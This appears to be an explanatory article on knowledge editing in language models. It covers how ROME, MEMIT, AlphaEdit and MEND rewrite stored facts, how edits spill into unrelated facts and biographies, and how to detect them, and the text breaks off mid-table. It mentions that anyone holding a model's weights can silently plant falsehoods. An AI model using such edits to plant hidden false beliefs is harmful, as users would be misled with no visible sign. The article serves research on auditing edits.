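# Edited language models: how silent changes to a model's knowledge affect what it writes, and how to detect them

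## How a fact in a language model is edited, and why the change can spread

Knowledge editing changes what a trained language model gives as fact without retraining it from scratch. A developer picks a fact, such as the city where a landmark stands, and an algorithm alters a small part of the model so that it gives a different answer. Most of the techniques appeared after 2020. Much of the later work builds on ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. One ROME edit took about two seconds on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

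Developers can use such edits to correct errors and update old information, but anyone with the model's weights can also use them to plant a falsehood. In both cases, the edit often also changes facts that it should have left alone, and nothing in the text the model writes afterwards shows that it was edited. Below, the original model is the model before any edit, and the edited model is the model afterwards. The target fact is the one the edit should change. A collateral change is a change in any answer that the edit should have left alone.

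### From a prompt to the next word

A language model computes a probability for every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. The computation begins by swapping each token of the prompt for a vector, which is a list of numbers (1,600 of them in GPT-2 XL). The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 48 in this model, and each layer adds two contributions to each vector. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. A feed-forward step then works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final token by one more matrix, which yields a score z(w) for every token w in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

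P(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σ exp(z(v))

where the sum runs over all tokens v. The model draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and starts over. Given "The Space Needle is located in the city of", GPT reliably continues with "Seattle".

Saying that certain weights store a fact means that those weights cause the model to write "Seattle" rather than some other word. Meng and colleagues tested this causal claim on 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. They added noise to the vectors for the subject's name, and the average probability of the correct word fell from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent. They then reran the noisy prompt many times, restoring one internal vector from the clean run each time, to see which ones brought the answer back. Restoring a vector in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, raised the correct word's probability by 8.7 percentage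 points on average. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward steps.

This suggested that the second of the two matrices in the feed-forward step can be read as a memory. The first matrix, followed by a simple non-linear function, turns the token's vector into a longer vector k, which the editing literature calls the key. The second matrix, W, multiplies the key to produce the value, v = Wk, which carries what the model recalls about the subject. For example, multiplying the key for "Space Needle" by W gives a value that leads later layers to "Seattle".

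Researchers disagree about how literally to take "memory". *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) mentions the objection that such findings show correlations, and that the neurons need not store facts in any ordinary sense. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) refers in its subtitle to "surprising differences" between locating a fact by causal tests and editing it. The argument below requires only that changing W changes the answer.

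### Why developers edit, and with what

Retraining a large model to fix a handful of answers is far too expensive. The usual alternative is retrieval, which fetches relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. This helps when the model lacks information, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the fetched text often contains irrelevant material that misleads the model, and that retrieval gives no fine control over which piece of information changes. Editing is meant to provide that control, and the edited model runs as fast as before.

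Researchers classify editing methods in different ways. *ROSE* (2026), for instance, lists retrieval and trainable add-on parts as separate families. The useful distinction for studying what an edit leaves behind is between methods that change the model's weights and methods that don't.

Three families of methods edit facts by changing the model's weights. Locate-then-edit methods, such as ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, pick the layers that seem to store a fact and use a formula to compute a small change to them. Learned editors use a second network to compute the change. In MEND, this network converts the gradient for the new fact (the direction in which ordinary training would push the weights) into a weight change. Training the editor takes hours or days, but each edit then takes about a tenth of a second. Changes computed for different facts can cancel one another, so MALMEN, a successor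 to MEND, combines them by solving a least-squares problem. Fine-tuning, the oldest approach, continues training the model on texts that contain the new fact.

Add-on memories leave the original weights unchanged and store the new fact beside them. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) describes three. SERAC keeps a cache of new facts and a classifier that checks whether a prompt concerns one of them; if so, a separate model answers. GRACE uses an adaptor to steer the signal between layers, and MELO stores new facts in small inserted blocks of parameters. Removing the add-on undoes the edit, which makes these methods much easier to audit, provided the auditor can see that there is an add-on. Edits can still interfere with each other. *EngramEdit* (2026) writes revised facts into a memory whose entries become active when certain word sequences occur in the prompt. Several edits may share an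 entry, and disabling it removes all of them.

### The ROME update

ROME has three steps. It first computes the key k∗ of the subject, by running the model on the subject's name after several short random openings and averaging. It then searches for a value v∗ which, if W returned it, would lead the model to give the new object. The search includes a penalty for altering how the model completes "[subject] is a", so that a tower remains a tower when it moves to another city. The last step changes W so that k∗ now yields v∗:

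ΔW = r k∗ᵀC⁻¹ / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

ΔW is the matrix that ROME adds to W. The residual, r = v∗ − Wk∗, is the gap between the value the edit needs and the value W returned before the edit. The symbol ᵀ marks the transpose, which turns a column of numbers into a row. C is a square matrix that summarises which keys occur in ordinary text. It is the sum, over a large sample of keys, of each key multiplied by its own transpose. C⁻¹ is its inverse. The denominator is a single number that scales the change so that the output for the edited key changes by exactly r. Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 keys, taken from every kind of token in random Wikipedia articles, not only from names.

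ROME's formula gives the change that makes the edit succeed fully while keeping the total disturbance over a sample of keys as low as possible. Suppose the change has the form r uᵀ, a column times a row. It then moves the output for any key k by (uᵀk) r, and the edit succeeds fully if uᵀk∗ = 1. Among all rows that meet this condition, ROME uses the one that minimises the sum of the squared movements over the sample. That sum is proportional to uᵀCu, and the row that minimises it is k∗ᵀC⁻¹ / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗). (No change of another form does better.) The output for any particular key may still move. According to *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026), the edit suppresses retrieval of the old fact without erasing it.

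### How much of an edit reaches another subject

Take some other subject, with key k, and apply the update to it:

ΔW k = r × (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

The edit moves the output for the other subject in the same direction r as the output for the edited subject, scaled by a number called the other subject's share of the edit. The edited subject has a share of 1. If the other subject's share is 0, its output does not change at all.

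The share depends on C as well as on the two keys, as an example with two-number keys shows. Let k∗ = (1, 0) and k = (0.6, 0.8). If C is the identity matrix, meaning that the sampled keys spread evenly in all directions, the share is the overlap of the two keys, 0.6, so the other subject receives 60 per cent of the edit. Now let C have the rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), meaning that the two entries tend to rise together in ordinary text. The correction by C changes the row u to (1, −0.5), which cuts the share by two thirds, to 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2.

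The second C reduces the sum of squared shares over the whole sample from 1 to 0.75, but it also spreads the edit to a third subject, whose key is (0, 1). That key has no overlap with k∗, so with the identity matrix its share would be 0. With the second C its share is −0.5, which means that half the edit reaches it in reverse.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived the same share and showed that it is zero exactly when the two keys are at right angles after whitening, a rescaling by C that evens out the directions of ordinary text. If a layer had room to keep every fact at right angles to every other, edits would have no side effects. The researchers measured the shares in several model families, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1, and found overlap in every layer of every model. Most shares were close to zero, but the distribution had heavy tails on both sides. Larger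 models had smaller overlaps. Each edit contributes the share multiplied by that edit's residual. Over many edits these contributions add up, and they affect earlier edits as well as the model's original facts.

The shape of that distribution matters more than its average when judging whether to trust an edited model. An edit with these shares barely affects most subjects but shifts a few considerably, so a random spot check will mostly land on subjects that barely changed. A shift in one layer also doesn't always change the model's answer. Later layers turn the shift into new scores for the possible words, and the correct word loses only if the change in scores exceeds its lead. The same share can therefore leave the answer about one fact unchanged but make the answer about another wrong.

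The formula gives almost no protection to other facts about the edited subject. In GPT-style models each token draws only on the tokens before it. When the model reaches the last token of "Space Needle", it has not yet processed "is located in the city of", so the key cannot depend on the words that follow. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that a subject's keys in Llama 3 were highly similar across different prompt templates. The share is therefore close to 1 for the Space Needle's height and its architect too. Only the choice of v∗, with its penalty on "[subject] is a", protects these facts from the edit, and that penalty covers little. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to attribute the video game *Sonic Drift 2* to Microsoft. The edited model then wrote that Microsoft had used the game for years "as a standard for Microsoft Office".

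Fine-tuning has no such formula, because it changes many weights over many steps, but its side effects also seem to depend on overlap. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained a small Qwen model on 8,000 facts that it already gave reliably and 8,000 that were new to it. Its accuracy on other well-known facts, which were kept out of the training, peaked at 93 per cent and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. When they trained on known facts alone, accuracy stayed near 96 per cent. They then varied the names of invented subjects. Names that resembled real ones caused forgetting that grew steeply with the number of subjects. For example, after the model learned that a made-up city called Bergadena is in Greece, it made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Random identifier strings caused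 almost no forgetting, even with a million new facts. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that new facts push out old ones for lack of space, but it is what one would expect if the forgetting comes from shared representations.

### Many facts at once: MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME writes one fact at a time, and repeated use wears the model down. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT to write thousands together. It collects the keys of all target facts as the columns of a matrix K and their residuals as the columns of R, and computes

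ΔW = R Kᵀ (C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

Here C also includes a weight, typically 15,000, which sets how much the old keys count relative to the new ones. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) showed that ROME and MEMIT have the same objective of preserving old keys while memorising new ones. ROME requires the new fact to come out exactly, while MEMIT allows some error on the new facts in order to disturb the old ones less. For a single fact, the MEMIT formula gives the ROME update multiplied by a/(1 + a), where a = k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗. This shrinks every subject's share by the same factor, including the target's, so the proportions between them do not improve.

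MEMIT makes up for the shortfall by spreading the change over several layers, such as layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. At each layer in turn, it measures how much of the required change is still missing and divides that by the number of layers left. On 10,000 facts from a question-answering dataset, the edited GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7 per cent of the time, compared with 21.0 per cent when ROME wrote the same facts one after another.

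Facts edited in the same batch can also interfere with one another. *Orthogonal Representation Editing* (2026) tested edits that all use the template "The capital of [Country] is [City]". The shared wording gives the edits a common component, and they interfere when made with MEMIT. The paper's method, which removes that component by projection, reduced the overlap between edits to a sixth of MEMIT's.

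AlphaEdit, by Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), tries to rule out the damage to old facts altogether. It starts from a sample of keys K₀ that the edit must leave alone, usually the keys of 100,000 subject–relation–object facts from Wikipedia. It then finds the directions that these keys do not use and builds a matrix P that keeps only the part of a vector lying in those directions. The update is

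ΔW = R KᵀP (KₚKₚᵀP + KKᵀP + I)⁻¹

where Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits, so that new edits disturb them less, and I is the identity matrix, which keeps the solution stable. Every such update has the form ΔP for some matrix Δ. Since PK₀ = 0, it follows that (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀, and the outputs for the sampled keys stay the same however large the edit is.

The proof is sound, but it concerns K₀ and does not cover a key with a component outside the directions of the sample. In the two-number example, suppose the sample contains only k = (0.6, 0.8). AlphaEdit can then use only the direction at right angles to k. The row u becomes (1, −0.75) when scaled so that the edited key still gets its full change. The sampled subject's share is now 0, but the share of the unsampled subject (0, 1) is −0.75, which is worse than under either version of ROME.

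| Key | ROME, C = identity | ROME, correlated C | AlphaEdit shielding (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), edited | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | −0.5 | −0.75 |

The example exaggerates the risk, because a real layer has thousands of dimensions and far more room to keep subjects apart, but subjects that resemble the target may still be affected. The edit is confined to directions that the sampled keys hardly use. The target's key must have a component in those directions for the edit to work, and the keys of similar subjects may well have one too. Even the sampled keys are only approximately protected, because real data leave almost no direction completely unused. Fang and colleagues therefore treat a direction as free when its eigenvalue, a measure of how much the sampled keys use it, is below 0.01.

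Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the method and confirmed its main scores on the three original models. It kept working up to about 3,000 successive edits, but at 5,000 the share of edits for which Llama 3 8B preferred the new object to the old one had dropped from 99 to 49 per cent, which is about chance. GPT-J fell as low but had recovered by 10,000 edits, and they leave open whether the recovery is real. The method failed from the start on Phi-3 and Gemma-2, probably because their layers are arranged differently than the formula assumes. They call the guarantee local to a snapshot, meaning that it holds for the keys in the sample, provided the method has found the right key for each subject.

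### The four usual scores

Researchers judge an edit by a few scores. Meng and colleagues explain three of them using an edit that changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to baseball.

Success, or efficacy, is the share of edits after which the model gives the new object for the prompt used in the edit. For example, "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" should now lead to "baseball". Some tests require the new object to be the model's top answer, while others require only that it be more probable than the old one, which is much easier. Generalisation is the same measure on paraphrases of the prompt, such as "What sport does he play professionally?". Specificity, also called locality, is the share of tested facts outside the edit's scope that stay unchanged, so the model should still say that Kobe Bryant plays basketball. Portability, a later measure, is the share of the edit's logical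 consequences that the model gets right. If Jordan plays baseball, the model should mention a bat when asked about the equipment used in his sport.

A ripple effect is a change that an edit causes in a related fact. It is wanted if it follows logically from the edit, and otherwise it is a collateral change. Portability measures wanted ripple effects, which are hard to get because ROME writes at the subject's key, and a question that starts from the object uses a different key. Meng and colleagues note that a model stores "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from the reversed statement, so changing both takes two edits. Sometimes the model does produce a consequence of the edit. After an edit that moved Liberty Island to Scotland, GPT-2 XL placed it near Loch Lomond.

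Specificity is the measure most relevant to spread, but its value depends heavily on which facts the test includes. The question-answering benchmark zsRE checks an unrelated fact drawn at random. CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built for the purpose, checks subjects that shared the old object with the target. For an edit to the Eiffel Tower's city, these might be the Louvre and the Champs-Élysées. Meng and colleagues chose such neighbours because their keys lie close to the target's, where the formula predicts the largest shares. In AlphaEdit's own results, after 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, specificity rose from 31.9 to 32.6 on zsRE but fell from 89.5 to 67.9 on CounterFact.

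CounterFact also shows differences between editing methods that success rates alone would not. On GPT-2 XL, single edits by ROME, MEND and plain fine-tuning all succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time, but the score on the neighbours fell from 78.1 for the original model to 75.4 after ROME, 40.4 after fine-tuning and 37.9 after MEND. In one example, the edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine. The MEND-edited model then also described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as a medical scientist, while the ROME edit left Millikan's field unchanged.

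### What a tested record is worth after an edit

People who use a language model's answer usually trust it because the model has answered many similar questions, somebody has checked a good number of those answers, and most were right. They infer that the next answer is probably right too. Few of them have looked at the model's weights, and most would learn nothing from doing so. This inference is reasonable, and people rely on a thermometer or a reference book in the same way. But it assumes, usually without saying so, that the model has not changed since its answers were checked.

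An edit makes that premise false, because the record belongs to the original model and the edited model is a different function, even though the two agree on most inputs. The edit may have corrected an error and harmed nothing, but the old record is still weaker evidence for the edited model's answers. How much weaker depends on shares that the user cannot see.

Most of the record carries over, since most shares are close to zero, and for a casual question that may be reassurance enough. It helps less when a particular answer matters, because the record does not show which answers have changed. Rechecking at random is a slow way to find out. If an edit has changed one answer in a hundred, a check of 50 random questions will miss every changed answer about 60 per cent of the time, and it takes roughly 300 questions to bring that risk down to 5 per cent.

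Whoever made the edit can do much better, because they know the target and can test its paraphrases, its neighbours and other facts about the same subject, where the formula predicts most of the damage. An outsider who has heard about the edit can run the same tests, but one who hasn't has no reason to retest the model and will keep citing results from before the edit. *Has this Fact been Edited?* argues for disclosure on similar grounds, because users could trust an answer more if they knew whether it came from the original training or a later edit, and a developer facing a wrong answer would know whether to search the training data or look for an unauthorised change.

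## What edited models write about people: biographies after a single edit

A biography is a hard test for an edited model because it puts together many facts about one person. The usual scores cover only the first few words after a short prompt, but two studies from 2024 looked at longer text. Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues (*Flex Tape Can't Fix That*, 2024) tested whether edits do more harm to what a model writes about some groups of people than about others. Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (*Long-form evaluation of model editing*, 2024) measured how often an edited model's passages contradict true statements. Both studies edited models with about 7 billion parameters or fewer, and later work has repeated only parts of the experiments on newer models.

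### The three tests in SeeSaw-CF

Halevy and colleagues built the SeeSaw-CF dataset, with 3,516 edits to five properties of real people: gender, field of work, citizenship, place of birth and native language. They compared MEND, MEMIT and a constrained form of fine-tuning on GPT-J. They then ran MEMIT on Llama 2 and Mistral, using both the base models and the versions trained for chat or instructions.

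The cross-subject test checks the same property for other people. Suppose an edit changes the native language of Thomas Joannes Stieltjes from Dutch to English. The test then asks for the mother tongue of Barack Obama and of other people whose native language really is English. Its score compares how far the right answer leads the edit's old value before and after the edit:

D = [P_after(English) − P_after(Dutch)] − [P_before(English) − P_before(Dutch)]

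If the lead shrinks from 0.6 to 0.4, D is −0.2. A score below zero therefore means that the model has lost confidence in the right answer. (The study also mentions negative log probabilities, which would reverse the sign, but its formula uses plain probabilities and its tables treat negative scores as losses.)

Scores above zero are harder to interpret because the people in this test share the new value with the target, whereas CounterFact's neighbours share the old one. An edit that spreads to these people pushes the model towards an answer that happens to be right. After MEND edited people's gender, the scores for other people were between 0.89 and 0.98 in every racial group with data. The edited model had probably begun to give the new gender to almost everyone, which this test would count as an improvement. Halevy and colleagues write in their discussion that gender edits reduce the model's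 confidence in the gender of Asian people, Black people and several other groups, but all their GPT-J scores by race for gender edits are positive.

The cross-property test checks whether the model still gets a different property of the same person right after an edit. For example, after an edit to a physicist's gender, the model must pick the physicist's field of work from a list of candidates. SeeSaw-CF has 100 to 200 such prompts per edit in a single wording, so the averages apparently include other people.

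In the open-ended test, the model continues a prompt made up of the person's name and a phrase such as "is known for". GPT-3.5 compared 59,520 pairs of texts written before and after an edit, and three people judged a sample of 252 pairs.

### Which groups lose, and under which method

The cross-subject losses are uneven, but no single group comes off worst throughout. These are GPT-J's scores by the region that the researchers assigned to each person's ethnic group:

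| Region | MEND, citizenship | MEND, place of birth | MEMIT, native language |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | −0.02 | −0.15 | −0.04 |
| Western Europe | −0.03 | −0.14 | −0.08 |
| Eastern Europe | +0.06 | −0.10 | −0.06 |
| East Asia | −0.28 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Africa | −0.20 | −0.09 | +0.03 |
| Middle East | +0.06 | no data | −0.07 |

MEND's citizenship edits give the clearest evidence of unequal harm. The model lost the most confidence in facts about Black and East Asian people who were citizens of African and Asian countries. It kept most of its confidence in facts about citizens of North American countries, whatever their race. Halevy and colleagues suggest that edits disturb facts about North America less because the training data contain more about the region. This is plausible, but only 2 of the dataset's 90 citizenship values are in Africa and 6 in Asia, so the comparison between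 continents rests on very few countries.

The pattern reverses for place of birth. Fine-tuning and MEND lowered scores most for North Americans and Western Europeans, while MEMIT raised scores for every group. Differences between men and women were small under all three methods. For example, after MEND's citizenship edits, scores fell by 0.096 for men and 0.083 for women.

When the researchers ran MEMIT on all five models, confidence fell most often in Mistral-instruct. It fell in 10 of 30 cases by race (33 per cent), 9 of 35 by region (25.7 per cent) and 3 of 8 by gender (37.5 per cent), where a case is one group combined with one property, such as Jewish people and place of birth. All three drops by gender concern men. About two thirds of the 22 drops are no larger than 0.001, and the largest is 0.014. Drops this small would seldom change an answer by themselves, though an average this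 small can hide a few large changes.

The effects were much larger in the cross-property test. Before any edit, GPT-J picked the right field of work 24 per cent of the time. After an edit to gender, it did so 17 per cent of the time with fine-tuning, 7 per cent with MEMIT and 2 per cent with MEND. When MEMIT was used to edit gender in Llama 2 and both Mistral models, accuracy on the same question fell by 31 to 33 percentage points. It fell by only 6 points in Llama 2's chat version, which may have been more robust to the edit or less accurate to begin with. The study reports only the changes for these models, not their starting accuracy. Edits to birthplace and citizenship also made answers about work less accurate, but edits to work or birthplace barely affected answers about gender.

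### What the annotators found

Three annotators based in the United States read descriptions of people that GPT-J wrote before and after a MEMIT edit. For each of seven flaws, they marked whether it was more present before the edit (−1), more present afterwards (+1) or equally present (0). Gender edits had an average score of 0.51 for sexism. Citizenship edits averaged 0.17 for xenophobia, 0.08 for unprompted religious content, 0.06 for racism and 0.05 for classism. All these increases were statistically significant, while edits to a person's field of work produced no significant increase.

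Some of the texts no longer described a person. After an edit changed the physicist Arthur Leonard Schawlow's gender to female, the model began its description by calling him "a female cat". After an edit changed the mathematician Michel Chasles's citizenship from French to stateless, the model described him as a legal concept that arose after the Holocaust.

It is less clear that the edit created the prejudice. Most gender edits in the sample went from male to female, and most citizenship edits went from a European country to one in Asia, Africa or the Middle East. The original model may show the same prejudice when it writes about women and people from those countries, in which case the edit only moved its subject into one of those groups. Comparing descriptions before and after an edit cannot separate these explanations, but comparing the edited descriptions of Schawlow with the original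 model's descriptions of real women in physics could. The harm to the person described is the same either way, and Halevy and colleagues point out that transgender women are among the people who would need an edit from male to female.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026), a more recent comparison, suggests that changes of identity are not peculiar to GPT-J. It reports that an edited model described entertainers as exiles, prisoners and assassination victims, which it calls "wholesale identity rewrites".

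### Measuring factual drift

Rosati and colleagues studied how far an edit spreads through a passage and into neighbouring topics. For each edit, they had the model write two texts independently. The first is about the edited subject, such as the Eiffel Tower after an edit that moves it to Rome. The second is about something closely connected with both the subject and the value the edit replaced, such as the Champ de Mars in Paris. The prompts list properties to cover, such as the architect or the country, without giving the answers.

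They scored the texts with a survey and a classifier. The survey rates, on a seven-point scale, whether a passage reflects the edit, whether the older facts in it still hold, whether it contradicts itself, and whether the two passages contradict each other. The classifier takes a passage and a true statement, such as "The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1889", and labels the passage as supporting the statement, contradicting it or doing neither. Factual drift occurs when longer texts written after an edit become less accurate about facts other than the edited one. Here it appears when the edited model's passages contradict a larger share of the true statements than the original model's do.

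Human volunteers rated texts for only 12 edits, so the researchers trained smaller language models to imitate ratings by GPT-4 and by the volunteers, and applied them to 300 edits per method. The average ratings for the chat version of Llama 2 were:

| Method | Subject passage reflects the edit | Other facts about the subject hold | Facts about the related entity hold | The two passages agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
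| No edit | 2.2 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 6.6 |
| ROME | 5.4 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| MEMIT | 5.4 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 5.1 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 6.1 |
| MEND | 3.1 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| New fact in the prompt | 4.7 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 6.6 |

The original model was rated 3.5 because it already got many facts wrong. ROME lowered that rating to 1.9. On this model, fine-tuning harmed factual accuracy almost as much as ROME did and harmed the prose more, making it wander off the subject and read less naturally. On these ratings, the study's main claim that ROME and MEMIT drift far more than other methods therefore holds against MEND but only narrowly against fine-tuning.

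MEND's good record on Llama 2 also has a simple explanation: its edits often didn't show up in the text, and an edit that fails does little harm. On the CounterFact edits alone, its rating for reflecting the edit was 1.6, compared with 1.2 for the unedited model. This explanation doesn't fit the GPT-J results as well, because there MEND reflected the edit better than ROME (3.2 against 2.8) and also kept more of the other facts (2.4 against 1.5). The researchers found no correlation between the two across samples, so a successful edit doesn't have to cause drift.

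### Why short answers did not predict the long ones

On CounterFact edits to the same Llama 2 model, the three methods had similar scores on the usual locality measure (96 for MEMIT, 94 for ROME and 92 for MEND). In the longer passages, however, the rating for other facts about the subject fell from 4.0 to 1.6 after MEMIT and to 1.4 after ROME, but stayed at 4.0 after MEND. Across samples, the short scores had almost no correlation with how well the models preserved facts in longer text (−0.08 to 0.05).

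Rosati and colleagues suspect that the short tests measure little more than which words tend to occur together. The formula for ROME suggests a more specific reason. Locality tests usually cover other subjects, whose share of the edit is mostly small, while a biography repeatedly mentions the edited subject, whose share is close to 1. *Relation Also Knows* (2024) added unrelated facts about the same subject to CounterFact and found that ROME-like methods did badly on them. Its own method edits at the words for the relation instead of the subject's name, and scored more than 30 points higher on this measure. Without further constraints, however, this spread the change to other subjects.

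The edited name can also cause errors just by appearing earlier in the text. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) compared possible causes of such errors. In two kinds of test, the probability the model gave to the edit's new object in answers where it did not belong correlated at 0.49 and 0.62 with changes in which earlier words the model attended to. The size and direction of the change to the internal vectors were much weaker predictors. Attention to the edited name can cause errors throughout a biography, which repeats the name every few lines, but not in a short prompt about another subject that never mentions it.

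Noise in the ratings may explain part of the missing correlation. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance, the human raters agreed at 0.55 on whether a passage reflected the edit, but only at 0.21 on whether the older facts held. Their agreement on contradictions within or between passages was close to zero, so those ratings deserve little weight. The finding of drift is better supported, because the people who labelled individual statements for the classifier agreed at about 0.65, and the classifier also found that ROME and MEMIT contradicted more true statements than the original model did.

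Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *ScEdit*, extended the comparison to Llama 3 8B. They asked the edited model for instructions that depend on the new fact, such as how to book maintenance for a Porsche Panamera after an edit that makes Ford its manufacturer. ROME made the model prefer the new object for 99.95 per cent of the edits, yet GPT-4 gave its instructions only 4.3 out of 7 for agreement with the new fact. As in the earlier study, freedom from contradictions was almost unrelated to the short-answer scores. It scored 6.6, close to the unedited model's 6.9, so text from this newer model could be coherent without reflecting the edit. The ratings did not cover the subject's other facts, so they do not show how much Llama 3 drifts.

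*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) tests whether models, including Gemma 3 12B, can carry an edit through extended writing. For Gemma, it measures how many words the output shares with a reference text, and this overlap can be high even when the output gets a person's birthplace wrong.

### One edited biography, sentence by sentence

In one example from Rosati and colleagues, MEMIT changed the French actress Jeanne Moreau's birthplace to Poland in GPT-J. The edited model then wrote one sentence about Moreau and three about Denis d'Inès, the French actor who taught her.

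The first sentence says Moreau was born on 8 December 1948 in Warsaw and calls her "a Polish actress". The edit was meant to change her birthplace, which implies that she was not born in France. Polish nationality is a natural guess, but it doesn't follow, since people born in Warsaw can be French. Moreau was actually born on 23 January 1928, and a new birthplace gives no reason to change the date. The edit may not have caused this error, because the original GPT-J also got many facts wrong. To find out, we would need the original model's answer to the same prompt.

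The second sentence places d'Inès's birth in Krakow. He was born in Paris, and his birthplace has no connection to Moreau's, so this is a collateral change. The third sentence gives him a Polish father, a sculptor who moved to France in 1941 and worked as a professor in Paris. In the fourth, the family leaves for the United States "when war broke out". The Second World War began in 1939, two years before the father supposedly arrived in France, so the order of events makes no sense.

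A reader who knows French cinema will catch most of this. Other readers can't tell the five kinds of statement apart, because a deliberate change, its consequence, a guess, an old error and a collateral change are all written as plain assertions. The only warning in the text is the contradiction about the war, which concerns the father's travels rather than the edited fact. Comparing the two passages misleads the reader further, because the Polish teacher seems to confirm that the actress is Polish, although both details probably come from the same edit.

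Even passages that the researchers list as good edits mix true and false in this way. A fine-tuned Llama 2 writes that the philosopher Martin Buber was born in Bangalore in 1878, spoke Kannada at home, and earned a doctorate from Bangalore University in 1904. Both years are right, but Buber was born and earned his doctorate in Vienna, and Bangalore University opened only in 1964. The passage correctly mentions that Buber knew German and Yiddish, but attributes this to an invented father who traded between India and Germany. GPT-J, edited with MEMIT, writes that Buber was born in Dhaka and translated the Bhagavad Gita into Bangla. A reader could not tell from the passages alone whether somebody had edited Buber's birthplace, citizenship or mother tongue.

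### Whether some drift is desirable

A changed fact should change others, so a score that counts every departure from the old facts will penalize some correct behaviour. Rosati and colleagues raise this objection themselves. If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it can't also be in France. Less direct consequences of a counterfactual edit are uncertain. If Moreau had been born in Warsaw, she might well have been Polish and might never have met d'Inès. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) adds that randomly chosen new values can produce implausible changes, such as putting something somewhere it could not be. No text could be consistent with both such an edit and all the old facts.

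Given this objection, the best amount of drift is not always zero, but that doesn't justify most of the drift that the study found, for three reasons. First, we can say in advance which facts should change. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) lists, for each relation, the other relations that a change should affect, and treats the rest as facts to preserve. By that standard, changing a person's sibling may also change their mother, but changing their birthplace should not change their date of birth or give them a Polish teacher.

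People also wrote passages that were consistent with the edit and kept more of the old facts than the ROME-edited model did. They had a list of the true facts, which the model lacked, so the comparison somewhat favors them. Still, their passages show that the edits seldom required so many other facts to change.

The strongest evidence comes from edits that corrected a falsehood. A true fact can't require a model to contradict other true facts, so none of the drift after such an edit is desirable. On the corrections in the study, ROME still lowered the rating for other facts about the subject from 3.2 to 2.4 on Llama 2's chat version. The drop on CounterFact was larger, from 4.0 to 1.4, so invented facts may make drift look worse than it would be in practice. But in 58 per cent of the corrections, the model already knew the supposedly new fact, so the edit had nothing to fix.

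*DocMEdit* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested true updates on a larger scale, using changes to the introductions of Wikipedia articles between November 2023 and November 2024. The model had to reproduce each introduction with the new facts worked in and everything else unchanged. On Llama 2, the score for keeping the names and other entities in the unchanged parts fell from 55 to 39 after fine-tuning and to 35 after MEMIT. On GPT-J, it fell from 53 to below 2 after fine-tuning and to 6 after MEMIT. Each document needed nearly three new facts on average, many of them whole sentences, so the task was much more demanding than changing one birthplace. The researchers also deliberately chose older models so that the updates would be new to them. Across all the methods they tried, including retrieval, 78.4 per cent of the errors were additions that no supplied fact supported.

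## Ten small edits that changed answers on other subjects

Both biography studies looked for kinds of damage that the researchers had chosen beforehand. In May 2026, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues published an audit that doesn't require this choice, in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. They made ten ROME edits to Llama 3 8B, had the original and edited models respond to the same prompts in free text, and used other language models to describe the differences and test the descriptions. The edited model described entertainers as political figures, mentioned Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union where they were irrelevant, and more often wrote in favour of dominance or harm. Its scores on a Yes/No benchmark of attitudes barely changed.

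### The ten edits

The facts came from zsRE, and the experiment used ROME to write them into Llama 3 8B one after another. This was the base version of the model, which continues text and has not been trained as an assistant.

| Fact edited | New object | Score on neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas Farnaby's date of death | 1815 | 1.00 |
| Jane Seymour's father | Henry Seymour | 1.00 |
| Joan Standing's date of death | 16 May 2008 | 0.67 |
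| City where Abel Seyler lived when he died | Tirana | 1.00 |
| Year the Kh-58 entered service | 1980 | 1.00 |
| Gar Forman's university | Brown University | 1.00 |
| Bushra al-Assad's mother | Reba al-Assad | 0.50 |
| Where Mohammad Naseem lived when he died | Tajikistan | 0.67 |
| Year the SR N15X class entered service | 1990 | 0.60 |
| Rose Ann Scamardella's university | Columbia University | 0.60 |

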